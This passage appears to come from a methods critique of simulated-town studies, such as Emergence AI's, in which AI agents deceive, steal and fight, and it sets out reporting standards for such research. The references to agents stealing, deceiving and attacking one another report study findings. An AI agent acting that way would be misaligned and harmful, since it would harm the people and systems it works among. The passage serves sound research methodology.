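Believability is an especially poor test of whether deception and violence were learned, because role-play can also produce a convincing feud. Readers may also trust a log more when it resembles a good story.

The criticism applies most directly to studies that use language models as substitutes for people. Emergence AI can reply that it studies AI agents themselves, and that the agents in its towns run on the models that companies deploy. That is a fair reply about the models, but the towns are not real workplaces, and few deployed agents have a tool for punching others or die when they run out of credits.

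The company could test how far its results carry over to other settings. It would first measure how often agents running on each model steal in the towns, and publish a prediction of how the models will rank in a different setting. It could then give the same models a purchasing job with a budget they could misuse. If the models that steal more in the towns also misuse more money at work, the town results would have some predictive value. With only four models, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time, so the test would also need more models or several workplaces.

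### What to report

A study of deception or violence in a simulated population should report the following.

1. **The full script.** This includes all prompts, role texts, tool descriptions, emergency messages and hidden programs, with a record of when each one changed. The designers should state which harmful acts they expected the script to encourage.

2. **Model versions and settings.** Report the exact version, the provider, the dates of use and the numerical settings, including whether the model reasons before it answers. If a vendor offers only an undated name, say so, and run a fixed set of test prompts at the beginning and end of the study to detect changes.

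3. **The number of worlds.** Give the number for every condition, including those that crashed or that the researchers stopped early. Explain how they decided when to stop adding worlds.

4. **All outcomes.** Publish the main measures for every world in a table. If the text follows one world in detail, state the rule that selected it and show where it falls among the others.

5. **Planned analyses.** Before the first run, write down the definition of the act, the main comparison and the difference that would count as important. Analyses that the researchers thought of after reading the logs are still useful, but they need testing in new worlds.

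6. **Ablations and other controls.** Name each part of the script that might invite the act, and report what happened without it. If cost ruled out a control, say which explanation remains untested as a result.

7. **Logs and software.** Release the complete record of prompts, replies, tool calls, failed requests and changes to the world, along with the code that produced it. When a vendor's terms or privacy prevent this, an independent researcher could inspect the material and publish a separate count.
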